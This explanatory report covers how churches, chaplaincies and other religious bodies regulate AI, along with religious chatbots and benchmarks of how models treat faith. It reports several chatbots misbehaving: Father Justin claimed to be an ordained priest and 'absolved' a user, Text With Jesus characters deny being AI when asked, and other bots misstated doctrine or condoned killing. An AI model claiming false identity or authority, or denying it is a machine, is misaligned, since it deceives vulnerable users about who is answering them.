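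Pope Leo's request is not church law, and he did not say whether priests may use AI for tasks such as looking up a Greek word. The Southern Baptists' Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission has been more explicit. It accepts AI as a help in preparing a sermon but warns pastors against relying on "AI-drafted sermons", according to Christianity Daily's *ERLC Issues Caution Against Reliance on AI in Sermon Preparation*. In Britain, the AI Christian Partnership has published guidelines on AI in preaching, pastoral work and administration. Christian Today's *New guidance published to help churches use AI wisely* says many churches there have "silently adopted" the technology.

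### What American dioceses allow

The Pillar, a Catholic news site, compared the AI policies of American dioceses in August 2026 and found that few had published one. Some told the site they were still writing theirs. The published policies generally require a person to check whatever AI produces and forbid staff to enter confidential information.

Dioceses differ most on drafting. Denver lets staff use ChatGPT to draft emails and lesson plans. In Biloxi, Mississippi, employees need a supervisor's express authorisation to use AI. They may use it to proofread, summarise and do preliminary research, but not to write first drafts, and they must label their work to show how they used AI. Few other dioceses require a label.

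The Diocese of Orange, in California, has the firmest rule on pastoral work. It says AI must never replace human interaction where people need "empathy, spiritual guidance or moral discernment", such as in pastoral care, spiritual direction and preparation for the sacraments. But it lets staff use AI to create chatbots. A council of clergy and staff meets quarterly to update the guidance, according to the diocese.

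The two rules are compatible as long as the chatbot only gives out Mass times, but parishioners can ask it about other things. A mother looking up baptism classes may add that her husband doesn't want the baby baptised. To follow its own rule, the diocese would have to set up the chatbot to refer her to a priest at that point.

Denver bars staff from "relying on AI for moral, pastoral, or theological decisions". This rule is hard to apply because even a lesson plan involves such decisions. If a teacher asks ChatGPT for a lesson on marriage, the draft will either cover or omit annulment, the Church's finding that a marriage was never valid. Like a mufti under al-Sharif's rules, a teacher who checks the draft may not notice what is missing.

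The Archdiocese of Seattle's *Archdiocesan AI Policy* (2026) approves Magisterium AI, a chatbot that answers from Catholic documents, for research and for planning religious education. Staff may not use it as a substitute for counselling or spiritual direction, or to decide whether someone is ready for a sacrament. For example, a priest may use it to look up Church teaching on ventilators, but he must work out for himself what to tell a woman whose father is dying.

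Vatican City set a similar limit for its courts in guidelines that took effect at the start of 2025. Magistrates may use AI to organise their work and do research, The Pillar reports, but only a magistrate may interpret the law.

### Confidentiality

A priest who is unsure how to help a parishioner might describe her troubles to a chatbot, as he would to an older colleague. The Diocese of Paterson, New Jersey, forbids staff to give AI information in ways that could violate clergy confidentiality, or to use it for counselling advice without "proper professional involvement". But its policy also says that staff should archive all AI outputs, so even a priest who left out her name could create a lasting record of her troubles.

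The Archdiocese of Seattle prohibits staff from putting baptism and marriage records, pastoral messages or counselling information into free AI tools, because the companies may use what people type to improve their models. But staff may use Microsoft Copilot under the archdiocese's own licence.

Chaplains, who provide religious or spiritual care in hospitals and other institutions, also have to follow medical privacy law, which in the United States is mainly HIPAA. The fullest guidance for them comes from a task force of the Association of Professional Chaplains, the main American professional body. Its *Artificial Intelligence Vocabulary for Chaplains* (2026) warns that a chaplain who pastes a patient's spiritual assessment into ChatGPT to improve the wording may have broken the law, whatever the intention. Using a "temporary chat" setting doesn't remove the problem. The hospital must have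 a contract with the AI company that covers patient data, and a chaplain cannot make an unapproved tool acceptable by being careful.

A contract limits what the company does with the data, but colleagues inside the hospital may still see more than the patient expected. The association notes that hospital software may scan chaplains' notes or summarise them for the whole care team. Chaplains have always had some control over this because they decide what to write down. If a dying man talks about a son he abandoned, the chaplain can choose to record only that the man is grieving over his family.

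An AI scribe, which records a conversation and drafts notes from it, reduces that control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* (2026), Fabian Winiger of the University of Zurich and four colleagues note that these scribes make errors and that critics fear carers will perform for the recording. The dying man might also not mention his son if he knew that software was recording him.

British chaplains have less guidance on AI. NHS England's guidance on chaplains and patient data (Mistry and Burleigh, 2019) predates ChatGPT by three years. One of its principles is that chaplains need relevant information about patients to do their work. *NHS Chaplaincy*, NHS England's guidelines for managers, deliberately leaves out how chaplains should perform their duties. No British or Europe-wide chaplaincy body appears to have published rules on AI, so British hospital chaplains have to rely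 on data protection law and their hospital's own policy.

Army chaplains seem to have no published rules on using AI in counselling either. In *Chaplains as AI Ethicists in the U.S. Army*, Reed proposes that chaplains extend their long-standing work in ethics training to AI, but the proposal covers the army's use of AI, not the chaplain's. A rule would matter most in counselling, because American military law generally protects what a soldier tells a chaplain as a matter of conscience but gives no such protection to what the soldier tells a chatbot.

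### Writing and screening

The American association says that "AI cannot provide spiritual care" but can support the chaplains who do, although it acknowledges that chaplains disagree about particular uses. Like Leo, it worries about lost skill, since a chaplain who always lets software draft reflections or identify distress may gradually become worse at both.

The Association of Professional Chaplains is strictest with applicants for board certification. Its *Ethical Guidelines On Artificial Intelligence Use For APC Board Certification Applicants* allows them to check their grammar with AI, but not to use it to outline or draft their papers or to make the writing sound "more pastoral". The association's task force states that it used Claude to help write its own glossary. This is consistent with the rules for applicants, because their papers are supposed to show how they think, while a glossary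 only has to be right. By that standard, Pope Leo would presumably treat homilies like the applicants' papers.

AI could also help chaplains decide whom to visit. In *Meeting Patients Where They're At* (2025), an interview study, one chaplain describes a hospital that already uses AI to search patients' electronic messages and refer patients who seem to need spiritual care. If a woman writes to her nurse that she must have done something to deserve her cancer, the software could alert a chaplain who would not otherwise have heard of her. Another chaplain in the study says that staff refer too few patients from marginalised groups, and that searching the records might find those who are missed.

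The American association wants hospitals to test such tools on the people they serve, and wants patients to know when AI is influencing their care. It also warns that software that sorts language into positive and negative handles grief and lament poorly. A patient who prays Psalm 22, "My God, my God, why have you forsaken me?", may be in despair or praying as devout people have for millennia.

Mistakes in screening are easier to correct than mistakes in counselling, since a false alarm leads to one unneeded visit. Patients the software misses are worse off only if nurses stop referring people themselves. The larger problem is that better screening finds more patients for the same number of chaplains.

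### When no chaplain is free

The strongest argument for letting a chatbot talk to patients is that there are too few people to do it. The UK Board of Healthcare Chaplaincy (2025) describes chaplains as a small workforce. In *Pope Leo XIV tells priests not to use AI to write homilies*, Mares (2026) reports that Leo spoke to the Roman clergy about "fewer priests and more elderly". The pope praised lay people who take Communion to the sick, but said that this did not excuse priests from visiting the sick themselves.

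No published trial appears to compare patients who talked to a chatbot with patients who saw a chaplain or waited for one. The available studies report experts' opinions or chaplains' impressions of chatbots they tried.

Winiger and colleagues ran the largest of these, a two-round survey between May 2025 and January 2026. Chaplains, managers and academics rated statements about AI, saw how the whole group had answered, and could then change their ratings. Of 149 people invited, 102 completed the first round and 83 the second. In the second round, 95% of those who gave an opinion agreed that AI can help with administrative work, but only 42% agreed that it can help with direct contact with patients. The figure for direct contact rose to 63% when the question was about the future.

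The experts agreed more about rules than about the reasons for them. About 87% supported a rule that AI must not perform sacraments or lead rituals, but the group did not reach consensus that such rituals would be invalid or inappropriate. A hospital could therefore adopt the rule without resolving that question.

Of the panel's members, 95% wanted final responsibility to rest with a human, but 71% also agreed that AI may provide care independently for simple or routine tasks. All agreed that hospitals must base any use of AI in spiritual care on evidence that it is safe and effective. Hospitals do not yet have that evidence for conversations with patients. No one served on the panel as a patient, two-thirds of its members worked in North America, and three of the researchers took part.

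For *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026) had 18 university chaplains from four Nordic countries build chatbots with ChatGPT's tools. They asked each chaplain to make one chatbot for students in general and three for invented students struggling with identity, grief or faith. Most of the chaplains focused on what the chatbots lacked. One said the replies came too fast and a chaplain would spend far longer listening. Another thought the advice on finding meaning was correct but could have come from a self-help book. A third said a chatbot takes no responsibility for what it tells people.

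The complaint about responsibility is more lasting than the complaints that chatbots reply too fast and say too much, which a developer could fix. No students used the chatbots, and the chaplains were judging a possible competitor. One chaplain reported that some young people had talked to Snapchat's AI before coming to her. It seemed to have helped some of them, but they still wanted to see a person.

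Warmenhoven, Aartsen and Notermans, three spiritual carers at a Dutch hospital, replied to Winiger's survey in November 2026 with *Relating to AI in Spiritual Care*. They gave four leading models a scene in which someone sits beside a dying father and does not know what to do. The models did fairly well at explaining and reassuring. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote, "I move a little closer and take my time before I reply". The carers had asked it to act as a spiritual carer, but a chatbot that pretends to have a body would be a poor companion for a frightened person at night.

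The Dutch carers doubt that a person can fully meet an AI, since it will not die and has no crises of its own. They draw on the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, who distinguished meeting another being as a "Thou" from using it as an "It". But Buber thought, as they acknowledge, that a person could meet even a tree as a "Thou", and a tree does not know that it will die. Buber's account therefore does not rule out meeting an AI, and they leave the question open.

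A patient who is awake and frightened at night may have nobody to talk to but a chatbot, and a rule that only a person may talk to her doesn't help if no person comes. Hospitals can instead make chaplains available remotely. Mercy, an American Catholic health system, says on its *Spiritual Care* page that patients can reach a human chaplain at any hour through an app or their local hospital. Its chaplaincy director, Justin Martin, told Health Calls, a Catholic health-care podcast, that patients can message a chaplain as they would a doctor, and that the app has over 1.1 million users. He did not say how many of them write to a chaplain. A remote chaplain cannot hold the patient's hand, but can take responsibility for what the patient hears and ask a colleague to visit in the morning.

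When no human chaplain can answer a patient at night, even by message, a chatbot seems better than silence if it tells her plainly what it is, alerts a nurse if she is in danger, and books a chaplain's visit. The American association's glossary mentions chatbots as possible supplements to spiritual support but gives no procedure for this situation. The risk is that a manager will see the chatbot covering nights and decide not to hire a night chaplain. Chaplains have an obvious interest in raising this risk, but it is real, and a hospital could reduce it by committing to its chaplain staffing before it installs the software.

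A chatbot cannot give a patient some of what she may want. A hospital chaplain writing for AI and Faith, an interfaith network, describes being asked to pray at a bedside after a long silence, and argues that prayer is something people do, not a set of religious sentences. A chatbot can still find Psalm 23 for the patient to pray herself, as she could from a bedside Bible.

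## Chatbots that religious bodies have built, approved or rejected

Clergy have little control over what parishioners ask ChatGPT, and some believers have responded by building religious chatbots. Most of these chatbots come from private companies, universities or lay organisations, some of which work with clergy. Religious bodies rarely approve them formally, even when a chatbot's name sounds official.

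### The makers' case

Longbeard, a Catholic technology company, launched Magisterium AI in July 2023 to answer questions about Catholic teaching. After learning that Catholics were asking ChatGPT doctrinal questions, its chief executive, Matthew Harvey Sanders, had wondered whether his company could do better, according to Catholic News Service's *Catholic chat bot* (2024).

Sanders set out his defence most fully in November 2025, after Lily Abadal published "Beware of Catholic AI" in Public Discourse, an American online journal. Abadal argued that a chatbot built on a language model will always be prone to inventing things, and told readers to go to the Catechism instead. Sanders (2025) replied in *In Defense of Catholic AI* that people online are usually choosing between his chatbot and a secular one, rather than between his chatbot and a conversation with a priest. He argued that if Catholics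 stop building chatbots, people will take the same questions to models that he considers relativist and often anti-Catholic.

He also thinks critics hold AI to a standard that no catechist meets, since plenty of deacons and priests have explained the Trinity badly. Priests and catechists are also scarce. He told Crux that a ban would only drive people to private accounts "no one in the Church can see or shape" (Shiner, 2026, *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*). His company sponsored Crux, a Catholic news site, for many years.

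His claim about the secular alternative holds better for some questions than for others. *Magisterium AI in Theological Inquiry and Religious Education* (Ang, 2025) compares several chatbots' answers to three hard doctrinal questions asked early that year. Ang, a theologian at a pontifical university in Rome, preferred Magisterium AI's answers to ChatGPT's on two of the questions and found their answers to the third comparable. But ChatGPT explained Catholic teaching each time, because each question quoted Church documents. A question that doesn't mention Catholicism, such as whether abortion is wrong, doesn't prompt a general-purpose model to answer as a Catholic would, so a Catholic chatbot probably makes the most difference there.

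Sanders calls his product an "off-ramp" because it is meant to answer a question and then send the user to a parish, the sacraments or a spiritual director. By late April 2025, 510,173 people had typed about 2.06 million prompts, or roughly four each, according to company figures cited by Ang. That average is consistent with users getting an answer and going to Mass, but also with users trying the chatbot once and losing interest.

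### How Magisterium AI writes an answer

A tool of this kind retrieves documents to answer a question and links to them in its reply. At a demonstration in Rome in April 2024, Sanders asked what the Church says about Islam. The reply began "The Church regards Muslims with esteem", which closely follows a declaration of the Second Vatican Council, and cited six documents that a user could open.

Longbeard's library grew from 3,600 documents in September 2023 to 26,323 in April 2025, and Aleteia (2026), a Catholic news site, reported over 29,000. It includes encyclicals, canon law, the Church Fathers and works by theologians. Ang defends including the theologians' works, arguing that the magisterium has never ruled on most questions about scripture or history.

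The model still writes every sentence, so the library does not fully control the reply, and some of the content does not come from Church documents. Ang asked about fifteenth-century popes who let certain abbots ordain monks, although canon law reserves ordination to bishops and the abbots were only priests. Magisterium AI explained that the popes were meeting the needs of monasteries. Ang found this plausible, but the chatbot cited only the modern code of canon law for it. When he asked whether a Catholic should watch the 2024 film *Conclave*, the answer came largely from a web search.

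Choosing which document should take precedence is even harder. Philip Larrey, the priest who chaired the chatbot's advisory board, called the official documents a "small, consistent and narrow" body of text and said the chatbot would never give a false answer, according to Religion News Service's *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine*. Nicolas Torcheboeuf, who built a similar chatbot called CatéGPT, also counted on the texts not changing much, he explained in Catholic World Report's *Not all Catholic AI bots are creepy*.

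Catholic texts change, though, and they don't all carry the same weight. In 2018 Pope Francis rewrote the Catechism's paragraph on the death penalty. In 2021 the Vatican said that the Church could not bless same-sex unions, and in December 2023 it allowed priests to give same-sex couples informal blessings. In April 2024 Catholic News Service asked Magisterium AI whether a priest could bless people in a same-sex relationship, and it answered "no". Sanders replied that not every answer would be perfect and that users who suspected a mistake should talk to a person. By May 2025 the chatbot kept citing the 2023 declaration even when Ang explicitly told it to leave the document out.

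A chatbot can also mislead users by citing an old text, even an authentic one. In July 2023 a user asked why women cannot be ordained as priests, and the chatbot cited a passage attributed to Thomas Aquinas about women's "state of subjection". Longbeard fixed this, and the chatbot now cites modern documents. Ang concludes that developers must teach such systems to weigh how recent and authoritative a document is, and whether its language still conveys what the Church means.

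A chatbot can present an open question as settled. Phyllis Zagano, a scholar who has long argued for ordaining women as deacons, tested Magisterium AI for National Catholic Reporter in November 2025. It replied that the Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be deacons. The next month, a Vatican commission reported that the evidence weighed against ordaining them but did not yet permit a definitive judgement. Zagano is a party to the debate, but she was right that the Church had not settled it.

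Longbeard handles doubt mainly by warning users and referring them elsewhere. New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI* quotes Sanders telling users never to take an AI's word "on faith alone". When the essay's writer asked what God wanted from his life, the chatbot gave a general answer, wished him peace and suggested the Examen, a prayer for reviewing one's day. A spiritual director would have asked him about his life before suggesting anything. Gemini, by contrast, declined two of Ang's three questions. A curated library can therefore make a chatbot more likely to answer, and a developer who wants it to decline personal questions has to build that in separately.

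### Who checks it, and whether the Church has approved it

Two priests and several other people helped Longbeard choose the documents, according to The Religious Marketplace (2025), a blog about religion. Users can report errors and suggest additions, and Ang notes that the company accepts accountability for the system. In Catholic Stand's *Magisterium is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT*, Sanders says the product has no teaching authority and compares it to a law library rather than a judge. The product's name weakens his point, since "magisterium" is the Church's word for that authority.

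Some Catholics also disagree over whether the pope has endorsed such products. In 2025, Leo XIV sent a message to the Builders AI Forum, a gathering of Catholic developers that Sanders founded. He wrote that people who invent technology can share in God's work of creation, and asked developers to cultivate moral discernment. Sanders described this as "marching orders" to build tools such as his. The New Polity essay replies that the message does not mention a need for chatbots, and the passages Sanders cites support that reading.

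No Vatican office appears to have formally approved any chatbot for believers. A workplace rule in the Archdiocese of Seattle lets staff use Magisterium AI for research. In May 2026 Pope Leo approved a commission of seven Vatican departments to coordinate policy on AI. Its president, Cardinal Michael Czerny, says it would be wrong to "demonize" the technology and that the Vatican needs norms and guidelines for its own use of it (Shiner, 2026, *Catholic AI*).

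The Church's usual procedure for approving texts would be hard to apply to chatbots. Canon law requires a bishop's approval for catechisms, and a censor can read a whole catechism before it is printed, but nobody can read in advance every reply a chatbot will write. Sanders wants the commission to help create an authoritative Catholic benchmark, a set of test questions that measures how faithfully models present Church teaching. A bishop could then approve a version of a chatbot based on its results, but he would have to test it again whenever the company changed the model or the library.

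### Catholics who reject the form

An essay in New Polity, an American Catholic magazine, objects to Magisterium AI because it gives its answers in the form of a chat. The author accepts that the answers may be correct, and neither approval nor better answers would resolve the objection. The author thinks it is irrational to converse with something that cannot converse, even for a user who knows it is a machine, and compares this to an Israelite who danced around the golden calf while insisting that it was only a statue.

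The essay also argues that catechesis, or teaching the faith, is a form of witness. An apostle, a martyr or a parish catechist vouches for what he teaches, but when a chatbot writes that God is love, "no one is answering at all". This resembles al-Sharif's view that a mufti must bear responsibility, but it applies to plain information as well as to rulings. The argument is weaker where the chatbot quotes, because a pope vouches for his encyclical wherever it is read. It applies more strongly to sentences the model composes and to the good wishes it adds, since nobody feels them.

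A developer could answer much of this objection by building a tool that returns passages from Church documents without conversing with the user. Such a tool would be close to an ordinary search engine, which few Catholics oppose. But people who find a page of Latin titles intimidating would lose the help that leads them to use a chatbot.

The essay argues more broadly that Catholics have made Catholic versions of newspapers, radio, television and websites for generations, while faith in the West has declined. It concedes that these efforts may have slowed the decline, so the history does little to predict what a chatbot will do. Aleteia lists three Catholic chatbots for its readers but rejects AI on other grounds, saying that a Catholic slant does not outweigh AI's harm to humanity and the planet.

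Catholic chatbots are not necessarily careful, either. Truthly, which is on the list, advertises that it tells the truth while other AI is "built to agree with you." When Ang quoted a remark Pope Francis made in Singapore, Truthly replied, without citing sources, that the pope had "purportedly" made it.

### Father Justin and the AI Jesus

On 23 April 2024 Catholic Answers, a lay-run organisation in California that explains and defends the Catholic faith, launched a chatbot called Father Justin, which appeared as a bearded priest in a black cassock. The organisation had closed a question feature on its website years earlier because thousands of queries had overwhelmed its staff, and it hoped an animated character would appeal to young people, according to Catholic News Agency's *Catholic Answers pulls plug on AI priest ‘Father Justin’* (2024).

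The character "absolved" a woman after she used the words with which Catholics begin a confession, Deseret News (2024) reported. It told another user that a living bishop had ordained it and that it could perform weddings. Christopher Costello, the organisation's director of information technology, had been confident that nobody would mistake the AI for a human being, according to America (2024), a Jesuit magazine.

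A day after launching its chatbot "Father Justin", Catholic Answers removed the title "Father" and made the character a layman called Justin. The organisation's president, Christopher Check, joked that the character had not been laicised (removed from the priesthood) because he "never was a real priest". Check added that the organisation was "no less resolved" to use AI, according to OSV News' *Catholic Answers ‘no less resolved’ to use AI after ‘Father Justin’ brouhaha* (2024).

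The chatbot could answer ordinary questions sensibly, and it gave one reporter a sound explanation of why Catholics go to Sunday Mass. Its worst errors came from playing a priest. A language model in that role tends to write what a priest would say next, which after a confession is usually an absolution. Under canon law, a lay person who tried to give absolution would incur an interdict, a penalty that bars someone from the sacraments. Software cannot incur a penalty, so the organisation had to answer for the mistake. A priest who criticised the launch said the tool should have been "a plain search engine".

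Later that year St Peter's Chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, installed an AI Jesus on a screen in its confessional for two months. Marco Schmid, a theologian at the chapel, and researchers at a local university ran it as an experiment called Deus in Machina. *AI Jesus* (Kayser-Bril, 2025) reports that the organisers insist it never took confessions. Visitors held about 900 conversations with it, and roughly two-thirds of the more than 230 people who gave feedback called it a spiritual experience. Others found the replies trite. People who disliked it may have been less likely to fill in a form, so the two-thirds figure is a poor guide to visitors in general. Schmid decided against a permanent installation because the responsibility would be too great.

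The chapel supervised its AI Jesus and removed it after two months, but commercial apps have less reason to withdraw theirs. Text With Jesus, made by Catloaf Software, has thousands of paying subscribers, who can message Jesus, Mary, Joseph, Moses and most of the apostles. The app states that it uses AI, but its Jesus and Moses do not acknowledge this when asked, according to Dawn's *People of faith divided as AI enters religion* (2025). Stephane Peter, the company's chief executive, says the GPT-5 model behind the app is better than earlier ones at staying in character and can deny more forcefully that it is a bot. He says the app is meant to educate.

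Ang thinks a chatbot could teach people about popes and saints by speaking as them, much as Dante wrote speeches for saints in the *Divine Comedy*. But when Ang had GPT-4o play Jesus and told it that he often felt abandoned, it replied, "My beloved, I have never left your side." Dante's readers know that he wrote the speeches, and the saints in his poem don't reply to a reader's own grief. Ang recommends caution and cites the Vatican's warning that AI is a tool, not a person.

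Two American brothers, Peter and Thomas Cooney, created Acutis AI, a Catholic assistant that had about 5,000 users in July 2026. Olea (2026) reports in *As Church weighs AI's future, brothers behind Acutis AI urge Catholics to innovate* that they designed it to remind users that it is software. It can also alert parents when a child asks about subjects such as suicide.

### Muslim chatbots and state fatwa software

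A chatbot that spoke as the Prophet Muhammad would offend Muslims more deeply than an AI Jesus offends many Christians. In a well-known hadith, the Prophet warns that anyone who deliberately attributes a false saying to him will go to hell, and such a chatbot would invent sayings in every reply. Muslim developers have mostly built tools that search and explain texts.

In 2019 Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched Virtual Ifta, which began with questions about prayer. These suit an automated service because muftis answer the same ones repeatedly, and few of the answers depend on a dispute between two people. The department ended the programme within two years because government priorities had changed, so the closure is weak evidence about the quality of the answers.

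Egypt announced a project for AI-assisted fatwas in January 2020, according to CSIS. Its minister of religious endowments later had AI write a sermon and rated it 8 out of 10. Rumours then spread that the government would use AI to prepare Friday sermons, which imams write, and the cabinet's media centre denied them. CSIS thinks the episode worsened existing tension over state interference in the clergy's work. Even an imam who accepts AI may object to an AI sermon because the state would control the AI. "AI Fatwa", Dar al-Ifta's own model, could raise the same suspicion.

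Iran's largest seminary, in the city of Qom, has partnered with a leading AI research centre there. Mohammad Ghotbi, who ran a technology centre in Qom, said in 2023 that AI could not replace senior clerics but might help them issue a fatwa in five hours instead of fifty days. Most of the time saved would come from using AI to search the sources, which al-Sharif's guidelines for muftis also allow.

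Saudi Arabia has placed robots in the Grand Mosque in Mecca that answer pilgrims from a stored collection of replies. When none fits the question, officials say, the robot can connect the pilgrim to a mufti by video. This follows the distinction between information and ruling more closely than any of the Catholic chatbots do, because the robot only repeats what scholars have already said and a mufti handles new cases. The system requires muftis on call, which a state can afford more easily than a start-up.

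Individual developers have reached far more people than they could supervise. Raihan Khan, a student in Kolkata, released QuranGPT in 2023, and it crashed under the demand on its first day. Waleed Kadous, a computer scientist, built Ansari, an assistant that retrieves passages from the Quran and hadith. He worries that models flatter users and focus on them instead of their community, which may lead believers towards more individual practice.

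In December 2024, a state-backed research institute in Qatar released Fanar, a national family of general-purpose Arabic-language models. Fanar sends religious questions to a separate component that searches Islamic texts before answering. Users don't have to choose a religious app, which answers Sanders's worry about people who ask a general model first. But the system may fail to recognise a religious question, for example if a wife writes that her husband shouted "you are divorced" and doesn't mention Islam.

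### Hindu, Buddhist and Sikh responses

No single authority speaks for all Hindus, and individual programmers have taken the lead in building Hindu chatbots. Several with names like GitaGPT appeared in early 2023, including one by a Google engineer in Bangalore. They answer users' personal questions by drawing on the Bhagavad Gita, the scripture in which the god Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna that it is his duty to fight, even against his own relatives.

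Journalists who tested some of these chatbots in 2023 found that a few condoned killing when duty required it. The replies had a basis in the text, but Krishna was speaking to a particular warrior before a particular battle, and Gandhi read the whole war as an allegory of the struggle within each person. A teacher can tell a student which commentator he follows, but a chatbot that answers in Krishna's voice hides the fact that its answer is an interpretation. Developers can easily stop a model from endorsing murder, but the problem would remain for ordinary questions, such as whether a son must take over his father's business.

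Buddhist institutions have been more willing to experiment. Seiji Kumagai, a professor of Buddhist studies at Kyoto University, developed BuddhaBot with a technology company and Kojun Higashifushimi, the head priest of the Shoren-in temple in Kyoto. The 2021 version matched a user's question to answers the team had prepared from early scripture. BuddhaBot Plus, which followed in 2023, uses a ChatGPT model to explain the passage the older program selects, so users can see which words are scripture and which the model wrote. The team has also worked with Bhutan's Central Monastic Body on a version for monks, who are a sensible first group of users because they can judge an explanation better than beginners can.

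In 2019 another Kyoto temple, Kodaiji, introduced Mindar, an android in the form of Kannon, the bodhisattva of compassion. Mindar delivers a set sermon on the Heart Sutra rather than conversing, so the temple knows every word in advance and the android cannot make Father Justin's mistake. Tensho Goto, a priest at the temple, said that Buddhism means following the Buddha's path, so it doesn't matter whether a machine or a tree represents him. Buddhist tradition also holds that Kannon takes whatever form will help people.

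Sikhs have a particular reason to object to chatbots that invent or alter sacred words. They revere their scripture, the Guru Granth Sahib, as their living Guru, because the tenth Guru, who died in 1708, named it as his successor. A chatbot that posed as a Guru would therefore be claiming the scripture's role, and misquoting a verse would misrepresent the Guru's words.

In 2025 the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee, which manages the Golden Temple and other historic Sikh shrines, complained to AI companies that their tools made errors about Sikh scripture and history and generated images of the Gurus. That year a gathering called by the Akal Takht, the highest seat of Sikh authority, opposed films that portray the Gurus, including animated and AI-made ones. Neither step rules out computers in worship, and many gurdwaras use software to find a verse and project it while singers perform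 it, because the program shows the standard text unchanged.

The table compares eight of these projects.

| Chatbot | Builder | Religious supervision | Sources | What it refuses or refers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magisterium AI | Longbeard | Priests helped choose documents; no formal Vatican approval known | Over 29,000 Catholic texts, some web search | Refers doubtful cases to people | In use since 2023 |
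| Father Justin | Catholic Answers | The lay-run organisation itself | Scripture and Catholic teaching | Failed to refuse a confession | Lost priestly title after one day in 2024 |
| AI Jesus, Lucerne | Chapel and local university | A theologian at the chapel | New Testament and online religious texts | Confessions, according to organisers | Ended after two months in 2024 |
| Virtual Ifta | Dubai's Islamic affairs department | The department itself | Answers on Islamic practice | Covered only prayer at first | Ended within two years |
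| Fanar | State-backed Qatari institute | Built to reflect Islamic values | Islamic texts for religious questions | Sends religious questions to a separate search | In use since 2024 |
| Text With Jesus | Catloaf Software | None; its maker has spoken to clergy | GPT-5 | Its Jesus does not admit to being AI | Thousands of subscribers in 2025 |
| GitaGPT | Independent programmers | None | Bhagavad Gita | Some early versions condoned killing | Several versions online |
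| BuddhaBot | Kyoto University and a technology company | A Kyoto head priest; later, Bhutan's monastic body | Early Buddhist scripture | First version gave only prepared answers | Expanded with ChatGPT in 2023 |

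## Religious groups that want general-purpose models changed

Believers have to seek out religious chatbots, and far more people use ChatGPT than any of them. A believer with a spiritual or moral question will probably ask whichever chatbot is already on their phone. Some religious groups have therefore begun to measure how general-purpose models treat religion and to press AI companies to change the models.

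David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University in Utah, wants chatbots to send users to other people, including a religious community, when asked questions such as how to be happy. He told Sinai and Synapses, an American organisation concerned with religion and science, that he asks AI nothing about his own life because he has a family and a congregation to turn to. But he thinks this may be a "luxury belief", since people who ask a chatbot how to be happy may have nobody else.

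### How often models mention religion

Wingate is the academic lead of the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI). DZ Kalman, who interviewed him, said the idea for the consortium came from The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. When the consortium released its first studies in May 2026, Deseret News reported that its members are Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish) universities.

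*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models bring up religion when someone asks a moral or personal question without mentioning it. It used 205 questions from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared with researchers and 138 from Latter-day Saint materials and partner institutions. One person asked how to practise forgiveness, and another whether to end an affair with a co-worker.

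The researchers showed ten of these 343 questions to each of 1,125 American adults. Respondents rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). They then tested 27 models on 150 of the questions, giving the models no information about the user. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked the answers for religious references, and a single mention of prayer or an imam earned full credit.

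Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) summarises the results by topic. People expected religion in answers about grief 59% of the time, but models mentioned it 16% of the time. For family, parenting and forgiveness the figures were 55% and 10%, and for personal ethics 45% and 5%.

These figures exaggerate how often models neglect religion, because the researchers kept only the 150 questions with the largest mismatch between people's ratings and models' answers. Selecting questions this way is reasonable for a test that companies can try to improve on, but it gives a poor estimate of how models behave in general. Wingate and colleagues also report a gap across all 343 questions, though they acknowledge that the ratings measure what people expect, while the model scores measure what models do.

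The survey asked people to imagine a question coming up "between two ordinary people", not what they wanted from a chatbot. An atheist in Texas might well expect her neighbour to mention prayer to a grieving friend and still not want a chatbot to do so. The average rating was close to 3, which meant "maybe". All the respondents were American, and people in Japan or the Czech Republic might have expected much less religion.

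One of the paper's examples casts some doubt on the scoring. When someone asks what to do after making many mistakes in the past year, GPT-5.4 suggests apologies, a plan for next year and, if the mistakes were serious, a talk with a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The researchers say this answer has no religious content, although a spiritual adviser could easily be a priest. They are right that the answer omits confession and repentance, which many religions offer for this situation.

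Wingate and colleagues say their aim is calibration, which means that a model should recognise when religion is relevant without assuming that the user wants it. They do not want religion in every answer. A chatbot could mention religious help as one option, ask whether the user would like a religious perspective, or suggest talking to clergy. Wingate told Kalman that one sentence at the end of an answer would be enough.

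Their benchmark cannot measure calibration, though. A model that ended every reply with "some people find prayer helpful" would get full marks, even on a question about the age of the universe, one of the paper's examples of a missed opportunity. A comparison across the 343 questions gives better evidence. Well-calibrated models would mention religion most on the questions where people most expected it, but the correlation was only 0.257, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even this is hard to interpret, because people rated most questions similarly, leaving little variation for the models to match.

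### Advice about changing religion

A companion study, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), looked at whether models favour some faiths over others. A simulated user told a model that he had belonged to one group all his life, felt drawn to another, and wanted its thoughts. The researchers tested all 182 possible moves between 14 groups, including atheists and agnostics, on 20 models. GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Six people also rated 28 of the answers and largely agreed with its ratings.

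On average, models were most favourable to Catholicism, the Baháʼí Faith and Sikhism, and least favourable to Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The odds that a model would encourage someone to leave the Jehovah's Witnesses were 58% higher than the odds that it would encourage someone to leave Catholicism, and the odds that it would encourage someone to join them were 67% lower. Results for many other groups varied by model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it. Anthropic's models tended to discourage any change of religion, while the other companies' models tended to encourage whatever the user proposed.

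Models usually supported people who wanted to become atheists, but they supported people leaving atheism even more, which counts against the suspicion that AI companies promote unbelief. Wingate guesses that the companies have trained models not to disparage Jews and Muslims, after early models badly disparaged them, and that nobody has done the same for atheists or Jehovah's Witnesses.

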